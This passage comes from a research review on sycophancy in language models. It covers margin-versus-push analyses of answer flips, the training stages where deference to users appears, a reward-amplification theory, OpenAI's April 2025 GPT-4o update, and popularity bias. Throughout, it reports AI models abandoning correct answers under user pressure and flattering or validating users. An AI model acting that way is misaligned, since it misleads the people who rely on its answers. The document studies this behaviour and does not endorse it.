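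De Marez and colleagues then divided the difference between the models into two parts. The lead that the correct answer keeps under pressure is the margin minus the push, so

change in remaining lead = change in margin − change in push.

Instruction tuning raised the margin by a median of 10.75 logits, four times the median increase in the push. The tuned model kept the larger lead in 83.4% of the 28,704 paired observations.

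Much of the raw gain reflects a change of scale, since the standard deviation of the margins was 3.9 times as large in the tuned models as in the base models. After the researchers divided each figure by the model's own standard deviation, tuning still raised the margin by 1.10 units. The scaled push was 0.15 units larger in the tuned models, but the interval of −0.19 to 0.49 includes zero, so they found no detectable change.

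De Marez and colleagues treat the raw 10.75 logits as the relevant protection, because flips happen in raw logits. This could overstate the effect of the change of scale, which cannot prevent a flip by itself. The drop in flips must come from changes that remain after rescaling, mainly the 1.10-unit gain in margin.

The same gain in margin prevented more flips under some manipulations than others. Tuning reduced flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief, 6.3 points when the prompt cited other people, and only 0.7 points when it offered an explicit reward. Under the reward, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had changed, but changed 301 that the base models had kept. The median remaining lead still rose by 7.19 logits, because a large gain on an answer that was already safe raises the median without preventing a flip. A benchmark with only one manipulation could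 therefore show a clear benefit from tuning or almost none, depending on whether it used user beliefs or rewards.

### What size does to the margin and the push

De Marez and colleagues made the same calculation for the smallest and largest models in each family, keeping base and tuned models separate. The changes are medians, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| Change from smallest to largest model | Base | Tuned |
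|---|---|---|
| Margin, logits | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Push, logits | +0.85 | −1.44 |
| Remaining lead, logits | +2.19 | +9.55 |
| Paired cases where the larger model kept the larger lead | 81.0% | 94.1% |

In base models, the margin grew with size and the median effect of the same pressure rose slightly, though the effect fell on some questions and rose on others. In tuned models, the margin grew 2.7 times as fast as in base models, and the effect of the pressure fell.

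These changes are in raw logits, so part of the larger push in base models could again reflect larger logits overall. The smaller push in tuned models is harder to explain this way, because larger logits would have increased it. This is some of the best evidence that increasing model size can weaken a cue's effect, in addition to making the model's own answer firmer.

The calculation also helps explain why tuning harmed some small models. In models with at most 2 billion parameters, tuning raised the margin only modestly and made the models easier to push, by a median of 0.91 units after scaling. Removing the average differences in margin and push between base and tuned models in a simulation eliminated about 80% of the interaction between size and tuning.

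### Why base models seem not to improve

Flip rates alone would suggest that size does nothing for base models. De Marez and colleagues sorted each model's questions into four groups by margin and found no significant correlation between size and flip rate in any group. Yet the larger base model kept the larger lead in 81% of paired cases. An invented example with four questions shows how both results are possible:

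| Question | Small model: margin − push | Large model: margin − push | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 3 − 5 = −2 | Both models flip |
| 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Only the small model flips |
| 3 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | Only the large model flips |
| 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 8 − 3 = 5 | Neither model flips |

The large model has a higher margin on every question and a larger remaining lead on questions 1, 2 and 4, but both models flip on the same number of questions, two of the four. The larger leads on questions 1 and 4 don't change whether the model flips. Only the small model flips on question 2, and only the large model flips on question 3.

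On shared questions, the larger base models kept 716 answers that the smaller ones had changed, and changed 129 that the smaller ones had kept, so size reduced flips when the questions were the same. The flat correlation between size and flips probably also reflects the choice of questions, because a larger model can answer more of them and the additional ones are likely to be harder. Sorting by each model's own margins has a similar effect, since a large model's least certain quarter of questions may have much higher margins than a small model's least certain quarter.

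### How far these results extend

The paired comparisons use only 87 distinct questions, so the evidence is narrower than the number of observations makes it seem. The models also answered with a single token, choosing between two lettered options. The experiment did not test written answers, in which a model might mention the user's claim, explain the evidence and then reject it. It also did not test models with more than 32 billion parameters.

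De Marez and colleagues also suggest that training a tuned model to be less overconfident could make it easier to mislead, even if its accuracy without pressure stayed the same. This could happen if a large margin is what protects the model, because the training would shrink that margin. Their experiment did not include such training.

### Current frontier models

Developers and independent researchers also test the most capable models available, but they usually report flip rates or a judge's scores instead of margins. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 changed 4% of its answers to factual questions after a misleading suggestion from the user, down from 7% for Grok 4. A second test used pairs of conversations in which users held opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are or aren't real. Grok 4.20's replies differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, almost the same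 as Grok 4's 36%.

xAI also reports that the error in the model's stated confidence fell from 0.58 to 0.19 on a set of very hard questions. Better calibration and fewer changed answers can therefore occur together. This is only weak evidence against the conflict that De Marez and colleagues describe, because confidence stated on very hard questions may differ from the margin on a question the model can answer.

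Anthropic defines sycophancy more broadly, to cover unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the older Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5 also scored the results. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores depend on the chosen scenarios and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The scores also combine deference with flattery and apology, so a lower score could reflect only a change in tone.

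Making a model less agreeable can also make it colder or more dismissive. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. *FIGS* (2026), a test using multi-turn conversations, shows a similar trade-off in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven of them significantly colder.

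A test's wording can even reverse its result. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. Each model judged both options, so its own preference cancelled out. In five of six model families, older models agreed more when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, and newer models agreed less. The difference went from +4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

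The same models were still easy to sway with other wording. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all of them. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 48 points more after this statement, although it had agreed 28 points less after "right?". A benchmark that used only "right?" would wrongly suggest that newer models no longer defer to the user's opinion.

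Parikh also found that a tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than a confident "right?" in nearly every model, whereas more confident users caused more flips in the experiment by De Marez and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because a model can accept that either name might be the better one, but only one of two factual answers can be correct. The average effect of "right?" was −1.4, −7.1 or −17.0 points, depending on how Parikh phrased the neutral question, so a difference in agreement rates isn't a reliable measure of the push's effect. The results also can't show a trend with size, because developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts.

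### Firm answers or resistance to the user

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether a less sycophantic model is also less willing to accept good information. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's first answer. On half the questions, the first answer was wrong and the claim was correct. The claim came from either the user or a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a search tool.

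| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 rejected most claims from trustworthy sources, including correct ones, and distinguished only slightly between those sources and the user. A test that measured only deference to users would not show this and would rank Opus 5 far ahead. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that firmer initial answers could explain the difference between models. A stated opinion may influence Opus 5 as much as Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 may start with larger margins. Adoption rates alone can't show whether this is the case.

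To reduce this problem, they compared each model with itself, with and without a system prompt telling it not to give in to the user. The prompt didn't mention other sources, but the models adopted the sources' answers less often as well as the user's, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87). Differences between models can't explain this result, although the instruction could have made a model's initial answers firmer as well as weakening the push toward the stated answer.

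Shapira and colleagues measured the shift in log-odds directly in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used examples of deference to users to select 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, and set those weights to zero. Afterward, users' claims shifted the log-odds less, but so did claims from reliable sources, even when those claims would have corrected a mistake. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact. In these two models, at least, part of what makes a user's opinion persuasive also helps the model accept a correction.

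The frontier models' deference did not seem to depend on pleasing the user. In another test, the researchers told each model that either the user or only a private grader would see its answer, and the user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. A model can therefore defer to a user because it gives an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, even when the user will not see its answer.

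## Where in training deference to the user appears

A model that defers even when the user will not see its answer could still have learned to do so from earlier training on human approval. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like agreement, so preference optimisation teaches models to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the evidence for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, where they found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four tasks with free-form answers. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models (reward models trained to predict people's choices) sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one. Optimising responses against a preference model sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded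 that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An overall preference for agreement is therefore weak evidence that the data reward agreement with false claims.

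### When preference optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference optimisation makes a model agree more. (They are a different team from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad in the previous section.) They consider a prompt in which the user believes something false, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. The starting model has usually had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already. A reward model gives each response y a reward r(y), and training raises the expected reward while penalising distance from the starting model. The ideal result is

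new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β r(y)),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. Adding up the responses of each kind gives

new log-odds of agreeing = old log-odds of agreeing + log(m₁ / m₀),

where m₁ is the starting model's average of exp(βr) over agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over corrections. Agreement grows if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward. When β is large, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

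In this invented example, the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Every correction has a reward of 0. Nine tenths of the agreeing responses have a reward of −1 and the rest have a reward of 3, so the average reward for agreeing is −0.6.

| Strength β | m₁ / m₀ | Change in log-odds | New rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.34 | +0.85 | 37% |

Weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement with the user, and strong optimisation nearly doubles it. Preference optimisation of this kind mostly amplifies agreement that the starting model already produces. If the model had initially agreed 0.1% of the time, the same increase of 0.85 in log-odds would have raised the rate to only 0.23%.

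The difference in reward between agreeing responses and corrections comes from the raters' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing response over a correction. This average can be negative even when most votes favor agreement. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections but only 1% against a tenth. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the first nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09.

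Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. Public reward models scored the corrections higher on most prompts, but gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of them. The researchers then had a tuned model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models scored agreement higher and fell on the others.

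Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀).

In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.85, which cancels the increase and returns agreement to 20%. The resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary preference optimisation, among all models that agree no more than the starting model does. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement and recognise false claims during training. It also leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place, so its value depends on how sycophantic that model already is.

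### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a change in rewards contributed to sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

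The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable responses.

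Pre-release tests missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy specifically. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

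The episode is evidence that reinforcement learning can increase sycophancy. It is also evidence that reinforcement learning can restrain sycophancy, since OpenAI credits the main reward with doing so. It is weak evidence about where in training sycophancy first appears, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no results for earlier stages.

### Three studies that compare training stages

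In 2026, three teams looked for where deference to the user begins by testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during or after training. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and its tuned descendants. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested each stage of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish their training recipes. Gupta and colleagues compared base and instruct versions in five model families and followed one family, OLMo-2, through its intermediate stages.

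| | Yao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 7B to 8B in the main tests | 3B to 8B | 7B to 9B |
| Cue | A claim before the question, or an objection after the answer | Rebuttals, users' opinions and requests for advice | Seven kinds, from a user's guess to misleading examples |
| Reply | One letter | Free text, graded by another model | One letter |
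| Main measure | Push and changed answers at equal margin | Share of sycophantic responses | Number of flips |
| Proposed origin | Deference in pretraining, capitulation in post-training | Mostly pretraining and SFT | Mostly post-training |

Much of the apparent conflict between the three conclusions disappears when we distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving in to the user after answering, and consider how the base models were prompted.

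### Claims in the prompt

Yao and colleagues placed one sentence before a multiple-choice question, naming either the correct option or a fixed wrong one. The forty sentences they used differed in who the speaker was, how reliable the speaker was, and how forceful the wording was. The speakers included the user, a professor specialising in the topic, and a stranger who almost always gets such questions wrong. For each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the sentences by how far each one pushed the model towards a wrong option on questions it could answer.

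A further test compared ten pairs of sentences, for example to see whether the professor had more influence than the unreliable stranger. Across five lineages and four question sets, the base model and its released descendant agreed on which sentence had more influence in 196 of the 200 comparisons. Post-training therefore preserved most of an order that already existed after pretraining.

This is weaker evidence that base models judge credibility, because only one of the ten comparisons was between an expert and a source described as unreliable. Three compared a claim with a sentence that only mentioned an option, and four compared stronger wording with weaker wording from the same kind of speaker.

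The sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B") had a surprisingly large effect, between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement and a third to three quarters of the effect of the user insisting on an answer. In base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as this bare mention, and the professor's or the user's claim had an effect about one logit larger. Much of what looks like deference in a base model is thus a response to seeing the letter. No claim pushed a model away from the option it named, even when the speaker was almost always wrong and the claim should have counted against that option.

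Post-training widened the differences between sources in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where the professor and the user ended up two to four logits above a bare mention. In the Llama lineage, both stayed roughly where they had been in the base model. A small discount for the unreliable source also appeared in every lineage. These figures are in raw logits, and post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer by 2 to 20, so part of the widening could come from larger logits overall.

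Because of these larger leads, the tuned models changed fewer answers than their base models when the prompt contained a claim. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite for four of their five model families, three of which Yao and colleagues also tested. The table gives the share of usable questions on which each model switched to the answer suggested by a cue, which was either a user's guess or a fabricated earlier answer by the model. A question is usable if the model answers it correctly without the cue and, with the cue, either keeps that answer or switches to the suggested one. The shares are calculated from the counts in Gupta and colleagues' appendix.

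| Model | User's guess: base | User's guess: instruct | Fabricated answer: base | Fabricated answer: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 412 (0.5%) | 896 of 2,648 (34%) | 5 of 637 (0.8%) | 1,949 of 2,675 (73%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 of 660 (1.8%) | 425 of 2,998 (14%) | 3 of 655 (0.5%) | 1,166 of 3,036 (38%) |
| Mistral-7B | 19 of 225 (8.4%) | 811 of 2,217 (37%) | 7 of 215 (3.3%) | 1,456 of 2,185 (67%) |
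| OLMo-2-7B | 46 of 638 (7.2%) | 918 of 2,117 (43%) | 71 of 821 (8.6%) | 2,139 of 2,167 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 457 of 1,801 (25%) | 378 of 2,858 (13%) | 2,091 of 2,209 (95%) | 797 of 2,878 (28%) |

The four base models that rarely flipped also had far fewer usable pairs of prompts than their tuned versions. Qwen2.5's base model had the most usable pairs of the five and was the only one that flipped often. Gupta and colleagues note that Alibaba used instruction-tuned models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and write some of it, which might explain the exception, but they could not test this.

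A difference in knowledge alone can't explain why the base model had so few usable pairs. On MMLU questions with a user's guess, Llama's base model had 159 usable pairs and its tuned version had 971. Yet in tests by Yao and colleagues, the two versions scored 64% and 67% on a sample of MMLU questions.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", in both plain text and the chat template, which makes a letter the natural continuation. With this ending, putting a base model in the chat template changed little. Gupta and colleagues gave each base model the same text as its tuned version, including an instruction to reply with a single letter. A base model that cannot use that instruction might favour one letter throughout. If it always answered A, it would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never flip,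 so it would look perfectly resistant.

We can't tell from Gupta and colleagues' counts whether this happened, but Yang and colleagues saw such behaviour in a different test. They showed models people's descriptions of disputes in which an online community had judged the writer to be at fault, and asked for one of two verdicts on the writer. OLMo 3's base model judged 99.7% of these writers not at fault and SmolLM3's judged 0.2% not at fault, because each model gave nearly the same verdict to everyone.

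Evidence from inside the models also suggests that flip counts understate how much a user's guess affects base models. Gupta and colleagues took the prompts on which a tuned model had flipped or held firm, ran them through the base model, and tested whether its internal state distinguished the two groups. Given one prompt from each group, they could identify the flipping one from the internal state 70% of the time when the cue was a user's guess, compared with 54% when they removed the guess. For five other cues, the averages were 54% and 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A user's guess therefore seems to affect a base model's internal state even where it rarely changes the answer, which fits the findings of Yao and colleagues.

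Gupta and colleagues computed a separate direction for each cue in tuned models, defined as the average difference between a model's internal states when the cue changed its answer and when it did not. Subtracting that direction while the model answered restored the correct answer on 7 to 20% of the questions where the cue had changed it, compared with under 5% for a random direction. Directions for different cues overlapped strongly in Qwen2.5 but barely in Llama, where the directions for a user's guess and a fabricated earlier answer were partly opposed. Making a model less deferential to the user may therefore do little to reduce its tendency to stick to an answer it seems to have given.

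### Objections after an answer

To test capitulation, Yao and colleagues let a model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or an alternative answer. They sorted the questions by the model's original margin and recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer.

Three base models gave usable replies after the user objected. They abandoned almost none of the correct answers in their most certain fifth and at most 20% in each of the others, except that Qwen2.5 abandoned more in its two least certain fifths. The released models abandoned over half of their least certain correct answers and 6 to 52% of their most certain ones. OLMo-2's base model is excluded because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection.

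The shift toward deferring to the user was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most often at every level of certainty, and preference optimisation reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at each training stage. Preference optimisation is therefore not necessary for capitulation, and its effect depends on the developer's training recipe.

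Models changed their answers much more often when the user's reply named a wrong option ("I think the answer is B"). The tuned models switched to that option on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 changed all of its most certain answers at every tuned stage, and Mistral's and Llama's instruct models changed nearly all of theirs. Only Qwen2.5's instruct model kept most of its most certain answers. It changed about a quarter of them, a smaller share than its base model did, but nearly all of its least certain ones.

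Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would less readily give up answers it was certain of. The flip rates alone don't establish that, since a push of fixed size would also flip nearly every answer if it were larger than all of the margins. The results show that a large margin, which protects a tuned model against a claim in the prompt, may offer no protection once the user disagrees in conversation.

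Base models also sometimes switched answers when given a named alternative. Llama's base model did so on about half of the questions at every level of certainty, while Mistral's stopped switching as its certainty rose.

Yang and colleagues found far higher rates of deference in base models than Yao and colleagues did. They asked 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions, then presented a rebuttal whenever the model was right. The rebuttals ranged from a simple contradiction to a false claim with an invented citation. The base models switched to an incorrect answer in 59 to 78% of cases. Both studies tested the base model Llama-3.1-8B, so different weights cannot explain the conflict. It switched to a wrong answer after 59% of the rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' study, but in Yao and colleagues' study it abandoned at most 20% of its answers in any group after "Are you sure?".

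The two tests apply different pressure. Every rebuttal from Yang and colleagues named a wrong answer, and when Yao and colleagues did the same, Llama's rate rose to about half. Yang and colleagues also placed half of their rebuttals before the question, which tests deference to a claim in the prompt rather than capitulation. In the other half, the base model's prompt ended with "Revised Answer:". A base model continues text, and an answer with that label usually differs from the one before it.

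The free-text evaluation also differs in counting any change from a correct to an incorrect answer as sycophantic, whether or not the model adopted the user's claim. A base model that solved a problem at first but made a mistake on the second attempt would raise the score without deferring to the user. The high scores are therefore good evidence that base models change correct answers to incorrect ones under these prompts, but weaker evidence that they do so because the user objected.

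The pooled scores also hide opposite effects of SFT on the two subjects.

| Model | Maths: base | Maths: SFT | Maths: after preference optimisation | Medicine: base | Medicine: SFT | Medicine: after preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% |

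After SFT, all three models kept far more of their correct answers in mathematics than before, perhaps because they could work through the problem again. In medicine, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 gave up many more correct answers than before SFT, while OLMo 3 changed little. Preference optimisation then lowered the rate at which models gave up correct answers in five of the six comparisons. For Tülu 3, this matches the result of Yao and colleagues, although the two tests differ in almost every other respect.

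Gupta and colleagues tested something close to the reverse of capitulation by inserting a fabricated wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, with no objection from the user. OLMo-2's instruct model repeated the wrong answer on 99% of usable questions, but it also gave up all of its most certain correct answers when a user named another option. In both cases, it followed the most recent answer in the conversation, regardless of who gave it. Qwen2.5's base model also repeated the fabricated answer 95% of the time, so post-training isn't always the source of this heuristic.

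### What supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation add

Besides the rebuttals, Yang and colleagues used the opinion questions from Perez, Ringer and colleagues. They also used ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy in replies to requests for advice and similar messages. A judge model scores whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, and 50% is neutral in the opinion test.

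| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
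| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the model does after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

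In Tülu 3's opinion test, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is 92% of the later score, but this overstates SFT's contribution because it includes sycophancy already present in the base model. SFT added 12.7 of the 19.9 points gained since the base model, or 64%. In OLMo 3, it added only 8.0 of the 21.9 points gained by the end of training. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass a check. Late training stages other than preference optimisation can therefore add a good deal of sycophancy.

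SFT was also not always the first stage to raise the score. After mid-training, which is extra training between pretraining and SFT, SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 96.1% of the time. The same checkpoint gave way to only 24.5% of rebuttals, and SFT raised that rate to 53.4%. Comparing SFT only with the base model would hide this increase and make SFT seem to have reduced capitulation.

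The evidence that SFT increases deference is strongest in the social test. SFT brought the largest increase in validating replies and in replies that avoid direct guidance, while acceptance of doubtful premises was already common in base models. Among coherent replies to open-ended questions, the share that validated the user's feelings rose from 44% in Llama's base model to 65% in the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. The same judge found validation in 19% of replies written by people. The figures for base models are less certain because only 15 to 48% of their replies were coherent and relevant.

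But the social score in the table can stay almost the same while preference optimisation considerably changes how a model treats users, because the score leaves out some of the largest effects. It averages four measures and omits two that concern people whom an online community had judged to be at fault in a dispute. On those people's posts, preference optimisation raised the rate of avoiding direct guidance by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 points in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 it also lowered acceptance of the writer's premises by 17 points.

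These mixed results are compatible with the theory of amplification, in which agreement rises or falls depending on which responses earn higher reward on a given prompt. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections higher more often than not. The theory also assumes that the starting model sometimes agrees, and the SFT checkpoints do.

Gupta and colleagues' results for OLMo-2 also support an early change. The base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it answered correctly without a cue, and the model after SFT flipped on 57.7%. The totals include questions where the cue moved the model to a third option. After SFT, the cue directions were already similar to those in the final model. The base figure has the same weakness as the others from that study, so the true increase could be smaller.

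The pattern found by Yao and colleagues also appears in larger models. In tests of Llama-3.1 at 70B and Qwen2.5 at up to 72B, post-training again made answers much firmer, and the effect of a user's guess did not shrink with size. Llama's 70B base model was less firm than its 8B instruct model. Larger models gave more weight to the professor relative to the user in both base and instruct versions, so that shift probably comes from pretraining.

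Findings differ on whether base models resist bare objections. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare objection, and another in which capitulation grew mainly during preference optimisation. These results may also depend on the prompts, since researchers use different methods to test base models in conversation.

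### Sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of this deference in the training data. They computed an internal direction for agreeing with users' opinions and measured how strongly examples from each stage activated it. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples on average, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training.

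The number of examples is a poor measure of their influence, because SFT teaches a model to imitate each response, while preference optimisation teaches it to favour one response over another. In all three models, the preferred responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so preference optimisation pushed the models towards sycophancy even though its data were no more sycophantic overall.

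A high score is also doubtful evidence that an example is sycophantic. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of math problems about named characters, such as a farmer who weighs his cattle, and Tülu 3's is similar. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly measure tone.

Even if sycophancy enters a model during SFT, human preferences could still be the original cause. Much of the SFT data for these models came from other language models that had been through preference optimisation. A developer who trains on their replies could copy their sycophancy without collecting any human ratings. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of those other models do not publish how they trained them. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a public collection of human preferences,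 and it scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data for all three models.

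## Heuristics that depend on what the options mean

Option order, option letters and example labels are format cues, which don't depend on what the options mean. Content cues do, such as how famous a name is or whether an answer fits a stereotype. One hypothesis is that larger models stop using format cues but keep using content cues, so their heuristics become subtler instead of disappearing.

### Choosing the famous answer

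*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on 12,210 questions, many about named people and places. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, whose Wikipedia page gets more readers, over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici.

An option's popularity score is its number of Wikipedia page views, rescaled so that the most popular option in each question scores 1. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong candidates per question. The researchers then built six versions of each question by choosing three wrong options in different ways:

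- Random: any three candidates.
- Popular trap: the three most popular candidates, all more popular than the correct answer.
- Gradient: one candidate each of high, medium and low popularity, all more popular than the correct answer.
- Direct contest: the most popular candidate and two of medium popularity.
- Reverse: three candidates less popular than the correct answer.
- None of the above: "None of the above" is correct, and the other options are the most popular candidate and the two least popular.

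The main measure is the rank correlation between whether the model is right and how popular its chosen option is. A negative value means popular choices tend to be wrong. The high-popularity rate is the share of choices that fall in the more popular half of the options. The popularity gap is the average popularity of the chosen option minus that of the correct one.

In the popular trap, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models rose from 37.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 57.8% at 32 billion. The correlation stayed between −0.82 and −0.89, although values for single question sets fell slightly outside this range. Zephyr-7B, a preference-tuned version of Mistral-7B, had the same correlation as Mistral (−0.87). Abdallah and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor preference training reduces the bias.

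The correlation is poor evidence for this, because the popular trap largely builds it in. The correct answer is always the least popular option, so any mistake is a popular choice, whatever caused it. If every correct choice has a lower popularity score than every wrong one, with no ties, the correlation depends only on the accuracy p:

correlation = −√(3p(1 − p)).

The formula gives −0.75 for a model that guesses at random among four options. It gives nearly equal values at 37% and 58% accuracy, so we would expect the correlation to stay flat as Qwen2.5 grows. The table compares the formula with the reported correlations on EntityQuestions, the largest of the four question sets.

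| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, random options | Accuracy, popular trap | High-popularity rate, trap | Reported correlation, trap | Correlation from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 39.5% | 44.4% | 53.4% | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| 1.5B | 44.3% | 47.7% | 50.3% | −0.90 | −0.87 |
| 3B | 50.2% | 57.9% | 40.4% | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| 7B | 52.2% | 62.0% | 36.3% | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| 32B | 59.4% | 65.5% | 33.3% | −0.82 | −0.82 |

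The high-popularity rate fell as models got larger, although according to the paper's text it was above 55% at every size. The fall is equally poor evidence of a weaker bias, because a correct choice in the trap can never count as a popular one.

Accuracy was also higher in the trap than with random options, at every size. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out than obscure ones that fit the question. They argue that popularity still affects which mistakes a model makes, and point out that 29% of the mistakes in the trap were on questions the same model got right in the reverse version. But average accuracy was about the same in the two versions (43.8% and 43.3%), so models must have got questions right in the trap and wrong in the reverse version about as often.

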